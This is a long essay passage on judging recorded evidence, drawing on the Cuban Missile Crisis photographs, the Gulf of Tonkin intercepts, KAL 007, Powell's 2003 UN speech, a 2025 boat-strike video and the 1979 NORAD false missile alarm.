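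Photography of western Cuba stopped at the wrong time, after a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, covered the area on 29 August. At a White House meeting on 10 September, officials worried about losing another aircraft, because one U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory and another had been lost over China. They approved four short flights that avoided the anti-aircraft sites and therefore the west. Bad weather delayed the flights, and the last did not take place until 7 October. Few if any of the analysts working on Cuba were cleared to know the flight routes, and they were waiting for photographs of the west that no one had ordered.

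One observer reported seeing a convoy in Havana on 12 September carrying long objects under canvas. Under interrogation, he said they resembled the SS-4, a Soviet medium-range missile. Another observer reported seeing a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal, west of Havana, on 17 September. The reports reached analysts six days apart and agreed in many details, and the analysts tentatively concluded that both men had seen the same convoy. In early October, they used the reports to draw up a target card, on which they requested pictures of an area bounded by four towns and named the missile to look for.

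The CIA's analysts could not publish the two reports, but they could use them to choose where to send a plane to take photographs. A mistaken flight would do far less harm than a mistaken warning, so weaker evidence was enough to justify a flight. Kennedy approved the flight after a meeting on 9 October, and the weather cleared on the 14th.

### From the film to the President

Major Richard Heyser crossed Cuba in six minutes on the morning of Sunday, 14 October, and took 928 pictures. The best showed objects about three feet across, according to *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962* (Kent, 1972), an account by the officer who chaired the CIA's board of estimates. A courier flew the film from Florida to a naval laboratory outside Washington, where technicians developed it overnight. NPIC's interpreters received copies on clear film just before ten on Monday morning. By four in the afternoon they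 were almost certain they had found large surface-to-surface missiles, and about an hour later their director, Arthur Lundahl, told the CIA. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, heard that evening. He let the President sleep while the interpreters worked through the night.

The pictures showed at least fourteen canvas-covered trailers, each 67 feet long and nine feet wide. Eight were at one site and six at another about five miles away. The first site also had four objects that looked like launchers, and one trailer was backing up to a launch position. A third camp had tents and vehicles but no visible missiles.

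At the briefing the next morning, Kennedy asked how Lundahl knew this was a medium-range missile. "The length, sir," Lundahl replied, as quoted in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*. Kennedy asked which part he meant. Sidney Graybeal, a missile specialist, then showed him pictures of missiles the Soviets had paraded through Moscow.

The measured length narrowed the missiles to two types but did not settle which. In the transcript in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962), Graybeal explains that the SS-3 was 68 feet long and could reach about 700 nautical miles, while the SS-4 was 73 feet long and could reach about 1,100. The missiles in Cuba seemed to match the SS-3, but they could be SS-4s if they were lying without their nose cones, which added about five feet. At either length, they were too long to be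 an older missile with a range of 350 miles. That evening, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether the Soviets had any missile of about 65 feet that flew only fifteen miles. They did not, so the finding was serious even if the missiles were SS-3s.

The interpreters also relied on what they already knew about Soviet equipment. The National Security Archive's *First U-2 Photographs of Soviet Missiles in Cuba 1962* (2022) includes one of their reference pictures, an SS-4 missile in Red Square. They also had material from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had photographed secret documents, including missile manuals, for the Americans and the British. The CIA (1972) used the code name IRONBARK for most of this material, which ran to thousands of pages. Penkovsky's documents helped the interpreters recognise the missile but contained no warning that it was coming to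 Cuba. *SPYSCAPE's Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes a former CIA historian, Benjamin Fischer, who says that Penkovsky knew nothing of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's plans.

Interpreters depended heavily on having something to compare. The August flight had also photographed an unfamiliar missile site at Banes, in eastern Cuba. They had never seen its equivalent in pictures of the Soviet Union, and did not conclude until 14 September that it was a short-range coastal defence weapon. By contrast, they identified the much more dangerous missiles at San Cristóbal in an afternoon.

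The officials' confidence in the site layout was less consistent. In the morning, Lundahl told Kennedy that his analysts had never seen this kind of installation, even in the Soviet Union. The Americans had suspended their surveillance of missile bases there after losing a U-2 in 1960. By evening, the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, said the arrangement of four launchers in a line was identical to Soviet practice. A committee of missile experts had met all afternoon, which may explain the change.

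In the recording of that evening meeting, transcribed in Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Bundy questioned how the missiles had been identified. He knew that the agencies had kept charts of Soviet missiles for years, but said, "I don't know how we know." A mistaken identification would be catastrophic, he said. Carter cited IRONBARK and two years of observed Soviet test firings, but admitted that he would need the analysts to explain fully. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had spent part of the day trying to prove that these were not medium-range missiles. He had failed, but still considered their exact range a guess.

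Carter assured Kennedy that the missiles were genuine and not an attempt to fool the Americans, but he gave no separate evidence against decoys. He also saw no equipment for handling liquid oxygen and wrongly inferred that the missiles used solid fuel. The missing equipment ruled out liquid oxygen but not other liquid propellants, and the SS-4 burned liquids that did not need the elaborate refrigeration liquid oxygen does.

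New flights soon provided pictures to check against the first ones. Two U-2s had crossed the island on 15 October, before anyone told Kennedy about the missiles, and he authorised as many more flights as full coverage required. McCone (1962) recorded that McNamara telephoned him early on 18 October, greatly concerned by what those two flights had revealed beyond the three original sites. The table of contents of the CIA's *Part II Crisis October 16-28 1962* lists joint evaluations of the missile threat on 18 and 19 October and nine supplements by the 28th. To fool analysts who saw repeated photographs, a decoy would have had to change from day to day as a real site does under construction.

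### What the photographs missed

On 16 October, the interpreters could find no nuclear warheads. McNamara thought it inconceivable that the Soviets would leave warheads on unfenced ground, so he inferred from the missing fence that the missiles were probably not yet ready to fire. He was assuming that the Soviets would guard their warheads in Cuba as they did at home.

The first warheads had arrived by ship on 4 October. Carter mentioned a promising storage site at Bejucal, south of Havana, but said it differed from Soviet storage sites in many ways. Decades later, the historian Michael Dobbs identified Bejucal as the place where the Soviets had kept warheads. Comparison with known sites had helped interpreters find the missiles, but it led them away from the Bejucal bunker, which did not fit the pattern.

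As the Joint Chiefs of Staff prepared to invade, the Americans also did not know that the Soviets had brought nearly a hundred smaller nuclear weapons for use against an invading army or fleet. Low-flying aircraft later photographed a launcher for short-range rockets that could carry nuclear warheads, but a picture could not show whether the warheads were there. Many American veterans of the crisis learned of the smaller weapons only at a conference in Havana in January 1992.

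Analysts also underestimated the number of Soviet troops. There were about 42,000, roughly four times the American estimate during the crisis. In September, the CIA had estimated about 4,200 from the capacity of the passenger ships it counted, but the Soviets had packed soldiers into the holds of cargo ships. A genuine photograph of such a ship could still lead an analyst to count the machinery and miss the soldiers.

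### Had someone been able to forge the pictures

Even if anyone could have made a flawless aerial photograph in 1962, an outsider would have struggled to get one in front of Kennedy. Heyser, an American pilot, took the pictures with an American camera, and an American courier and technicians carried and developed the film. A Cuban exile could have handed a fake photograph to an interrogator at Opa Locka, but he could not have put it on Heyser's film.

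An insider is harder to exclude. Some Americans wanted an invasion, and in March 1962 the Joint Chiefs proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba. The civilian leadership never carried out the plan, called Operation Northwoods. Someone at the laboratory with similar aims might have replaced the film. He could have read the target card and drawn exactly the missiles it described.

| Check used in 1962 | Against an outside forger | Against an insider | Against dummy missiles |
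|---|---|---|---|
| American custody of the aircraft and film | Strong | Weak | None |
| Length and layout match Soviet equipment | Weak if he has similar documents | Weak | Weak if the Soviets built the dummies |
| Earlier reports of convoys | Useful if he has not seen them | Weak if he has read them | Weak, since dummies also travel by road |
| Repeat flights by other crews and cameras | Strong | Strong unless he controls every laboratory | Useful if the site changes as a real one would |

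The persuasive technical details would have lost most of their value, because a forger can draw a trailer of any length, including 67 feet. Independent collection would have kept its value best. From 23 October, Navy and Air Force jets photographed the sites from low altitude, with different cameras and at angles that a U-2 could not provide. A single forger would have had to corrupt several crews and laboratories and keep the pictures consistent with one another as construction continued.

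Kennedy could therefore have relied on much the same procedure, as long as he ordered the second set of pictures before acting. Other governments would have been in a weaker position because the United States controlled all of these checks.

### Persuading the allies

Before Kennedy announced the discovery on television on 22 October, he sent envoys to the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada, each with photographs and a CIA briefer. Some senior CIA staff worried that people would not believe the pictures, so the agency asked its officers to record how people responded. Kent, who went to Paris, based his account on these notes.

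The leaders judged the photographs mostly by who had sent them. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, looked at them for a few seconds and said that Kennedy's conviction was good enough for him. Charles de Gaulle told Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, that Kennedy would not have sent such a man with false information. Acheson persuaded him to look anyway, and de Gaulle picked out the anti-aircraft sites on the map and used a reading glass to examine the Soviet fighters on a Cuban airfield. Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, was more doubtful at first, but the photographs seem to have reassured him.

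In the terms of the Admiralty Code, Macmillan and de Gaulle gave the report a good number for credibility largely because they gave its source a good letter for reliability. They had little choice. Kent points out that a layman could recognise an aircraft but needed an expert to tell him that a long tent held equipment for checking missiles. The expert's word also did not prove that the fields were in Cuba.

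Journalists had less reason to trust the American government. On 23 October, most British newspapers doubted Kennedy's claim, and some mentioned the coming American elections and the CIA's past failures in Cuba. That evening, the American embassy in London gave the photographs to the press, with the place names removed. Television blurred them badly, and French newspapers printed copies made by an embassy employee who had taped four pictures to the floor and photographed them. Kent joked that readers might not have known the pictures showed Cuba.

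Readers accepted the story anyway, Kent thinks because their own governments had. His meeting with André Fontaine of *Le Monde*, who had questioned the American evidence in print, suggests another reason. Kent began by admitting that neither of them could tell whether the land was Cuban or what the objects were. Fontaine said he was prepared to believe him because Castro had just complained about American aircraft over Cuba.

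The complaint proved only that the aircraft had been there, not that there were missiles. But it supported the part of the story that no reader could verify, that American aircraft were taking pictures over Cuba. It was an admission by the other side, which had no reason to help the Americans, and a forger would have found it hard to arrange.

### Stevenson's two photographs

Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had shown a misleading photograph there eighteen months earlier. On 15 April 1961, bombers with Cuban air force markings attacked Castro's airfields, and another landed in Miami, where its pilot said he had defected. Stevenson displayed a picture of that aircraft as evidence that Cubans had rebelled without American help. But the CIA had painted the markings and organised the raid to prepare for the Bay of Pigs invasion, and nobody had told Stevenson.

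The photograph was authentic, but the CIA had faked the scene it showed and the story that went with it. Reporters noticed that the aircraft had a solid metal nose, whereas Castro's bombers of that type had transparent ones. Comparing the aircraft with known equipment did more to expose the story than any study of the film could have.

At the Security Council on 25 October 1962, Stevenson asked the Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, for a yes or no answer on whether there were missiles in Cuba. Zorin replied that he was not in an American courtroom and would not answer. Stevenson then had his staff put up enlarged photographs. One pair showed the same land near San Cristóbal, as open countryside in late August and with tents and missile equipment in mid-October. A layman could see that something had changed, but he had to trust the Americans about the place, the dates and what the equipment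 was.

Zorin reminded the council of the 1961 photograph and said that its members would not believe someone who had lied once. This was a fair argument about reliability, because a delegate grading American photographs of Cuba had a recent reason to lower the letter. But Zorin offered nothing to lower the number, such as another explanation for the tents or a picture of an empty field. The earlier deception had not come from an altered photograph either.

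Stevenson answered by inviting the Soviets to ask Cuba to admit a UN team, which he offered to direct to the sites. The offer mattered more than another enlargement would have, because inspectors could check the claim without trusting American film. It also carried little risk for a government sure of its pictures. On 16 October, Rusk had suggested an inspection by the Organization of American States, though he expected Cuba to refuse. Cuba never let inspectors in, but three days after the debate Khrushchev publicly agreed to remove the weapons. Soviet crews later uncovered missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American aircraft could count them.

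### Calling a genuine video a fake

Zorin had to attack the people presenting the pictures, but a government can now attack the recording itself. On 2 September 2025, President Trump posted a video of an American strike on a speedboat in the Caribbean. He said the strike had killed eleven drug traffickers from Venezuela. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was AI-made, citing an answer from Google's Gemini that this was very likely. Reuters ran an initial check with a tool that detects manipulation and found none.

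A chatbot's opinion was poor evidence, since even the best general-purpose model that Liang and colleagues later tested on crisis footage was often wrong. But the minister only had to give people who already distrusted Washington a respectable reason to dismiss the video.

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the *liar's dividend*. As people learn that recordings can be forged, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine one as fake. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured this effect in a paper published in 2024. In five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, participants learned about a real politician's scandal and then about a response the researchers had written for him. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support, among both supporters and opponents, than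 those who apologised or stayed silent.

The claim worked when participants read about the scandal, but had little effect when they saw it on video. That is encouraging for anyone who relies on recordings, but it may not last. The experiments took place before convincing AI video became common, and listeners have since grown more suspicious of genuine speech. The studies also concerned American politicians, and their audiences may judge a hostile government's video differently.

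A denial should matter very little to an analyst. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government always denies a false accusation and denies a true one nine times in ten. An analyst who first put the chance of guilt at 50% should lower it only to 47% after a denial. If guilty governments feared exposure and denied only half of the true accusations, the same denial would lower it to 33%. The easier it becomes to call a recording fake, the less such a claim should change the analyst's estimate. The dividend comes from audiences who have not adjusted for this.

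The Americans could have made the boat video easier to believe by releasing the original file with its position and time. They could not offer an inspection, as Stevenson had, because the boat was gone, whereas the missile sites had stayed in place for weeks. The clip also left out a second strike on the boat, which the White House confirmed in December 2025 and which reportedly killed two survivors of the first. A viewer who asked only whether the video was AI-made would have missed this more serious problem.

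The best public confirmation came from the opposing government, as it had with Castro's complaint in 1962. Within two weeks, Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, accused the United States of murdering the people on the boat.

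## Genuine recordings that misled: 1964, 1983 and 2003

The American video of the Caribbean boat strike was real but misled viewers by leaving out the second strike. An intercepted message can mislead in more ways, because someone has to decrypt it, translate it, match it to an event and decide whether to pass it on. No test for forgery will catch a mistake at any of these steps. American officials made mistakes at most of them in August 1964, when the United States bombed North Vietnam in response to an attack that never happened.

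### The Gulf of Tonkin

A real attack came first, on 2 August, when three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in international waters. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) explains that the ship was there partly to eavesdrop and carried 17 signals specialists. A few days earlier, South Vietnamese crews had raided two nearby islands under a secret American programme, and the North Vietnamese probably connected the raids with the ship. The Maddox and carrier aircraft drove the boats off. President Lyndon Johnson sent a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, and both ships went back into the Gulf.

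On the stormy night of 4 August, the two crews thought they were under attack again. Over about three hours they reported more than 20 torpedo attacks and fired 372 shells. James Stockdale, a navy pilot who flew low over the ships for an hour and a half, saw no enemy boats.

It was morning in Washington, where an intercept had led officials to expect an attack. In a secret 2001 study, Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, examined the agency's part in the Tonkin Gulf incident. The NSA declassified the study in 2005, according to the National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed"* (2005). In *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006), Hanyok defended his findings against a colleague.

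At 7.15 am Washington time, a Marine listening post in South Vietnam read part of a message as an order to attack. A navy post in the Philippines translated the same message as instructions for refuelling two torpedo boats. At 10.40, the Marines reported that the boats they had warned about were involved in a tow to another port, and that at least one could not start its engines. Two minutes later, the destroyers reported sinking an attacker. NSA analysts still accepted that there had been an attack, but suggested that unidentified craft from a base 70 miles away were responsible, although no intercept supported this.

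The early warning had already shaped the discussion. In a call at 9.43, transcribed in the National Security Archive's *LBJ Tapes on the Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Johnson that the ship was "allegedly" to be attacked that night, and they discussed what to bomb in return. The destroyers first reported torpedoes nine minutes later.

### One message, two translations

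At 1.27 pm, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two destroyers, cabled that many of the reported torpedoes "appear doubtful". He blamed freak weather effects on the radar and overeager sonar operators, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. In a second message, at 2.48, he was certain that the original ambush was real and reported that witnesses had seen what looked like cockpit lights, but he could not estimate how many boats had taken part. Over a lunch that ended at about the same time, Johnson had agreed to retaliate.

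A North Vietnamese battle report overcame these doubts. The navy post in the Philippines sent out two accounts of it soon after 12.30. In both, the North Vietnamese said they had fired at aircraft and "sacrificed two comrades". At 3.33, NSA headquarters issued its own translation, in which they had sacrificed two boats. Hanyok points out that the Vietnamese words *dong chi* (comrade) and *tau* (boat) have distinct meanings. When the White House asked about the difference, an expert told Johnson that "two comrades" could mean either two boats or two men.

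Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, saw both versions. At 4.08 he told McNamara there was a slight possibility that no attack had taken place, and at 4.40 he still had some doubt. The Pentagon sent the order to strike at 4.49, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Chronology of Events* (1964), but Sharp wanted confirmation before he let the carriers act on it, and he found it in the NSA translation. In a call that the Department of Defense recorded at 5.23, he told General David Burchinal that the enemy had admitted losing two ships. Burchinal replied that he had seen the message but could not tell whether it meant ships, because "they said comrades". Sharp said this was a different message that "pins it down better than anything so far".

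Both translations were of the same message, but nobody had compared them with the Vietnamese text, so Sharp took the second for new evidence that clarified the first.

The evidence that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs assembled that afternoon had the same weakness. They listed five grounds for believing in the attack:

- someone had lit up the Turner Joy and fired on her;
- a destroyer's crew had seen cockpit lights;
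- a North Vietnamese boat had shot at two American aircraft;
- the North Vietnamese had lost two boats;
- Sharp had concluded that there was an attack.

The third and fourth items on the list came from intercepts, probably of the same battle report, and Sharp also relied heavily on that report for his conclusion. Apart from what the sailors thought they had seen, the list depended largely on one message.

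That message described the battle of 2 August. In *40th Anniversary of the Gulf of Tonkin Incident*, Prados (2004) shows that the details fit the first fight, in which boats and aircraft exchanged fire, but not the second, in which no pilot met a boat. The times do not fit the second fight either, because the North Vietnamese sent their summary at about noon, Washington time, and the destroyers did not report that the attackers had broken off until 1.30.

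The destroyers kept Saigon time and the carriers used a clock one hour behind it, so anyone comparing times had to be careful. At 5.29, an admiral in the Joint Chiefs' meeting telephoned the command centre to ask what time it was in the Gulf. (Prados puts the Gulf seven hours ahead of Greenwich and twelve ahead of Washington, which cannot both be right in August.) An intercept should therefore carry the original text, the time the enemy sent it and the time the listening post received it, with both times on the same clock. A second team should translate it without seeing the first translation.

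### How little time there was

The Pentagon sent the strike order less than three and a half hours after Herrick asked for an evaluation. The aircraft began to launch at 10.43 pm, and Johnson announced the strike on television at 11.36.

McNamara had a reason to hurry. He told Sharp that he did not want to release news of the attack without saying what the United States would do about it, and by five o'clock the news agencies had the story. But Herrick had also suggested searching for wreckage in daylight. The pilots were already waiting for dawn to bomb, so a search would have delayed the strike by some hours, and the targets were fixed bases and oil tanks.

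The next morning, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told his staff that they had less evidence of a second attack than the day before, because analysts had removed double counting and mistaken signals. He still thought the attack had happened. On 7 August, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution almost unanimously, and Johnson used it as the legal basis for the Vietnam War.

### What the NSA left out

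Hanyok's more serious charge is selective reporting. According to the Naval Institute's account of his study, almost 90% of the intercepts that conflicted with the official story never reached the Pentagon or the White House. The NSA's summary of 5 August also contained errors that made the attack look better supported. It reported that a North Vietnamese officer "had met the enemy", but the field translation told him what to do *when* he met the enemy. Two aircraft that had supposedly shadowed the destroyers were looking at a North Vietnamese merchant ship.

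Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, replied in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no second attack and found it convincing that the battle report referred to 2 August, but denied that the agency had skewed anything. In his account, it sent its customers all the reports it had and told them about the uncertainty over "comrades". Hanyok answered that the Vietnamese text of the message and the field post's full translation are missing from the archive, although comparable documents from the same days survive. He conceded that there is no single conclusive proof of intent, but thought the pattern was most likely deliberate.

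The motive is still disputed. Whatever it was, Giles's defence would not have helped Sharp, because Sharp received both translations and did not realise that they were of the same message. A customer who gets every report also needs to know which ones overlap and which conflict.

Giles also argues that the missing radio traffic cannot prove there was no attack. That is true, but the silence was strong evidence against one. On 2 August, American posts had heard the boats talking to each other and to their headquarters. On the 4th, they heard only the battle report. Suppose, with invented figures, that an officer thinks an attack is as likely as not. A battle report is three times as likely to turn up if there was an attack as if there wasn't, since a late report of the first fight might turn up anyway. But if there was an attack, the posts would miss all the other traffic only one time in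 twenty. The report raises his belief to 75%, and the silence then lowers it to 13%, so an officer who sees the report but doesn't know about the silence would wrongly think an attack was likely.

### Korean Air Lines flight 007

Nineteen years later, American officials inferred too much from silence on another recording. On 31 August 1983, by Greenwich time, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people on board. The Soviet government did not at first admit that its pilot had fired on the airliner. On 6 September, Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador to the UN, played the Security Council a tape covering about 50 minutes of Soviet pilots talking to their ground controllers.

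The tape exposed an important Soviet lie. Moscow had said the airliner was flying without lights, but the pilot reported seeing them flashing. He also reported launching his missiles and destroying the target.

Kirkpatrick then argued from what the pilots had not said. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2471st Meeting* (1983), she told delegates that the pilot never mentioned warning shots, that nothing indicated he had tried to signal the airliner, and that none of the pilots had raised the question of what aircraft it was.

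Five days later, the State Department issued a corrected transcript, based on further work on the tape, in which the pilot reported firing bursts from his cannon about five minutes before he launched the missiles. He later told investigators that he had fired more than 200 rounds on orders and had flashed his lights. The Soviet news agency had claimed that he fired tracer shells, which glow in flight, but he said he had only armour-piercing rounds, which the airliner's crew may well not have noticed. The correction removed one American accusation but did not change who destroyed the airliner, and the Soviet version was still only partly right.

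Nobody else at the meeting could have caught the mistake. The UN's interpreters found the tape unintelligible, so they worked from the Russian and English transcript supplied by the American delegation. Delegates listening in other languages therefore heard translations of the American reading. If independent listeners had worked from the best copy of the audio before the meeting and marked the passages they were unsure of, they might have caught the reference to cannon fire.

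People also argued about what the tape left out. Kirkpatrick said that nothing had been cut and that the gaps were there because the recorder started only when someone spoke. She also told delegates that they would not hear the ground controllers. President Reagan had explained the evening before, in an address published by the Reagan Library, that Japanese listening posts had recorded only the pilots. The Americans therefore disclosed that half of the conversation was missing, but drew conclusions as if it did not matter.

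Soviet recordings that became public after the Soviet Union collapsed supplied some of that half. A controller had passed on a general's order that described the target as military and told the pilot to destroy it if it crossed the border. The controller had also asked the pilot if he could tell the type of aircraft, and the pilot had answered that it was unclear. Kirkpatrick was literally right that the pilots had not raised the question, but the controller had.

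The absence of something from a recording is good evidence that it didn't happen only if the recording would have captured it. Several posts had picked up the North Vietnamese boats clearly on 2 August 1964, so hearing nothing from them two days later was strong evidence against a second attack. On the Soviet tape, a listener could easily miss a sentence. If transcribers would miss a report of warning shots 40% of the time, not finding one lowers the probability that the pilot fired them only from 50% to 29%. Officials who present a recording should say which speakers, channels and minutes are missing before they say what nobody mentioned.

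### Powell's tape and the bunkers

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case on Iraq's weapons to the Security Council. Besides Curveball's claims, he offered intercepted telephone calls and satellite pictures.

In one call, dated 30 January, an officer at Republican Guard headquarters gave instructions to an officer in the field. According to the text of the speech at the National Security Archive, Powell quoted the headquarters officer as telling his colleague to "clean out all the areas", including scrap areas and abandoned ones, and to "make sure there is nothing there". The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that Powell had decided to add his own interpretation to the script, and that these phrases were not in the intercept. In the State Department's translation, the officer had sent a message to *inspect*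 the scrap and abandoned areas.

The difference reverses the meaning. Inspectors had found 12 empty chemical warheads on 16 January, and four days later Iraq promised to look for more. An officer who told his men to inspect scrap heaps for forbidden ammunition was doing what Iraq had promised. He could also have been hiding something, since a government with weapons to conceal would want to find them before the inspectors did. The call was about equally likely in either case, so it should have changed the delegates' beliefs very little.

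The Intercept calls the change deliberate. Powell may have believed he was only clarifying an obvious meaning, but his listeners could not separate his interpretation from the officer's words. The addition spread quickly. *Powell at U.N.*, a report by the US military's news service, DVIDS, describes the officer making sure that his colleague had "cleaned out" the storage areas, and attributes the wording of the call to a translation by American officials.

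Two weeks later, Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, complained in a written reply that he had been given seven minutes to answer a 90-minute speech, and accused Powell of fabrications and distortion (Aldouri 2003). A forensic examination of the tape could have cleared Powell of fabricating it, but only comparing his English version with the Arabic would have shown the distortion.

The satellite pictures had a similar problem. The White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003) places Powell's slides beside his words. Powell showed bunkers at an ammunition depot at Taji, north of Baghdad, and told the council that four of them held chemical munitions. He said one sign was a decontamination vehicle parked nearby. A later picture showed the site without these signs as inspectors arrived, which he took as evidence that Iraq had cleaned it up.

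The State Department's own intelligence analysts had warned Powell before the speech that the vehicle might be a water truck, which crews commonly keep nearby for fire safety when they move ordinary explosives. On 14 February, the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the council that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that any movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine. Iraq had declared the site and would have expected a visit. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of chemical weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991.

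A better slide would have separated what the camera recorded, a truck beside a bunker, from the analysts' conclusion that the truck was there for decontamination. It would also have given both dates and listed a water truck as another possible explanation. Delegates in 1962 had also depended on American captions. In 2003, however, UN inspectors were already in Iraq, so the council could have asked them about the truck before accepting the label.

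### Whether deepfakes draw effort from older errors

Every recording in these cases would have passed a perfect test for forgery. A service that responds to deepfakes by assigning its best people and scarce hours to detection may have fewer of both left to check a translation or a date. Writing "authentic" on a cover sheet could also make matters worse if a commander takes the label to mean that the caption is accurate.

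An analyst who looks for the original file and tries to establish when it was recorded and who recorded it will catch some forgeries and some misdated recordings. Studying pixels or voices for traces of AI will not reveal a mistranslation.

The launcher example gives analysts a way to divide their effort. The table uses the same figures as before, including the 1% chance of misreading a genuine video, and shows how far a convincing video should raise belief if analysts halve one risk or the other.

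| Chance of a forged video when no launchers are moving | Belief with no extra checking | Belief if analysts halve misreading | Belief if analysts halve undetected forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 1% | 74% | 79% | 79% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% | 34% |

Examiners should look for forgery first in an anonymous phone video, which falls in the last row. A service's own intercepts usually belong in the first row, because a forger would have to get a fake message onto an enemy's radio network. A garbled message in a foreign language is also easier to misread than a picture of a lorry.

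The commander had one such intercept, which mentioned a missile unit leaving its garrison. Before his staff count it as evidence for the launchers, a second linguist should check whether the unit *has left* or *is to leave*, and when the enemy sent the message. If it was a late report of last month's exercise, he learns almost nothing about tonight from it.

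## Requiring two kinds of sensor: false missile warnings, 1979 to 1983

An exercise can also mislead the service running it. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet missile attack appeared on live screens in the American command posts that would have responded to a real one. Officers rejected it within minutes, largely because missile warning, unlike most intelligence work, has a standing rule that one sensor's report is not enough to establish that an attack is under way.

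The rule is called *dual phenomenology* because it requires sensors that detect two different physical phenomena. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars then track the missile itself as a solid object. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), by two American senators who investigated the false alarms, calls this cross-check a critical feature of the system. The satellites have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also react to natural heat sources that resemble a launch.

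Four command posts shared the work. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, collected and analysed the data. The others were the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers. When something ambiguous appeared, officers at the four posts held a telephone conference at one of three levels.

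| Conference | Who joined | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | 0 |

### A simulated attack on live screens

The screens on 9 November showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained what had happened in a report to President Jimmy Carter. The report is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) by William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski.

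NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the data was false, so they began to alert other commands, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who also received data straight from some of the sensors, noticed that the picture did not fit a real attack. NORAD's staff began to notice this too, because their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that the conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's verdict at eight minutes after the data appeared.

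By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the plane from which the President would direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board. Sources disagree about how the nuclear forces responded. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown wrote within two weeks of the false alarm and had the records, but he was also defending the system.

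Staff had been testing software that simulated an attack, and its output somehow passed into the regular display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he still did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. Carter wrote on Brown's report that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball".

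The date of the episode's most famous scene is uncertain. Robert Gates, a later director of the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the President when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, as does Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), though Kimball's version of the same article dates them to 3 June 1980. The June alarm began at 2.26 in the morning, Odom monitored the conference that night, and the June fault could have produced the number 2,200. But Gates attributed the alarm to an exercise tape, which fits November. He was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the story may combine two nights.

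The false data of 9 November had everything a forger would want, though no forger was involved. It simulated a large attack convincingly enough to pass at first sight, and it reached the other command posts in the normal format over NORAD's own lines. A grader who based the reliability letter on the channel would have given it an A. A digital signature would not have exposed the data either, since NORAD really had sent it. It was exposed because the command posts also had separate lines from the satellites and radars, and the simulation was not on them.

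Brown assured Carter that a recurrence was no longer possible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, took a simulated target for a real one. The next day, during another test, a wrongly set switch caused a satellite ground station in Australia to send out test data as genuine. Staff recognised both errors immediately. In the second case, they had told every user about the test 72 hours ahead and lit warning lights in NORAD's command post.

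NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm but was not given the money. Afterwards, it got a complete copy of the system at another site for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress. A service that makes synthetic recordings to train its analysts or test its detectors has the same reason to pay for separate machines, since labels and warnings fail when someone forgets them.

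### Random twos

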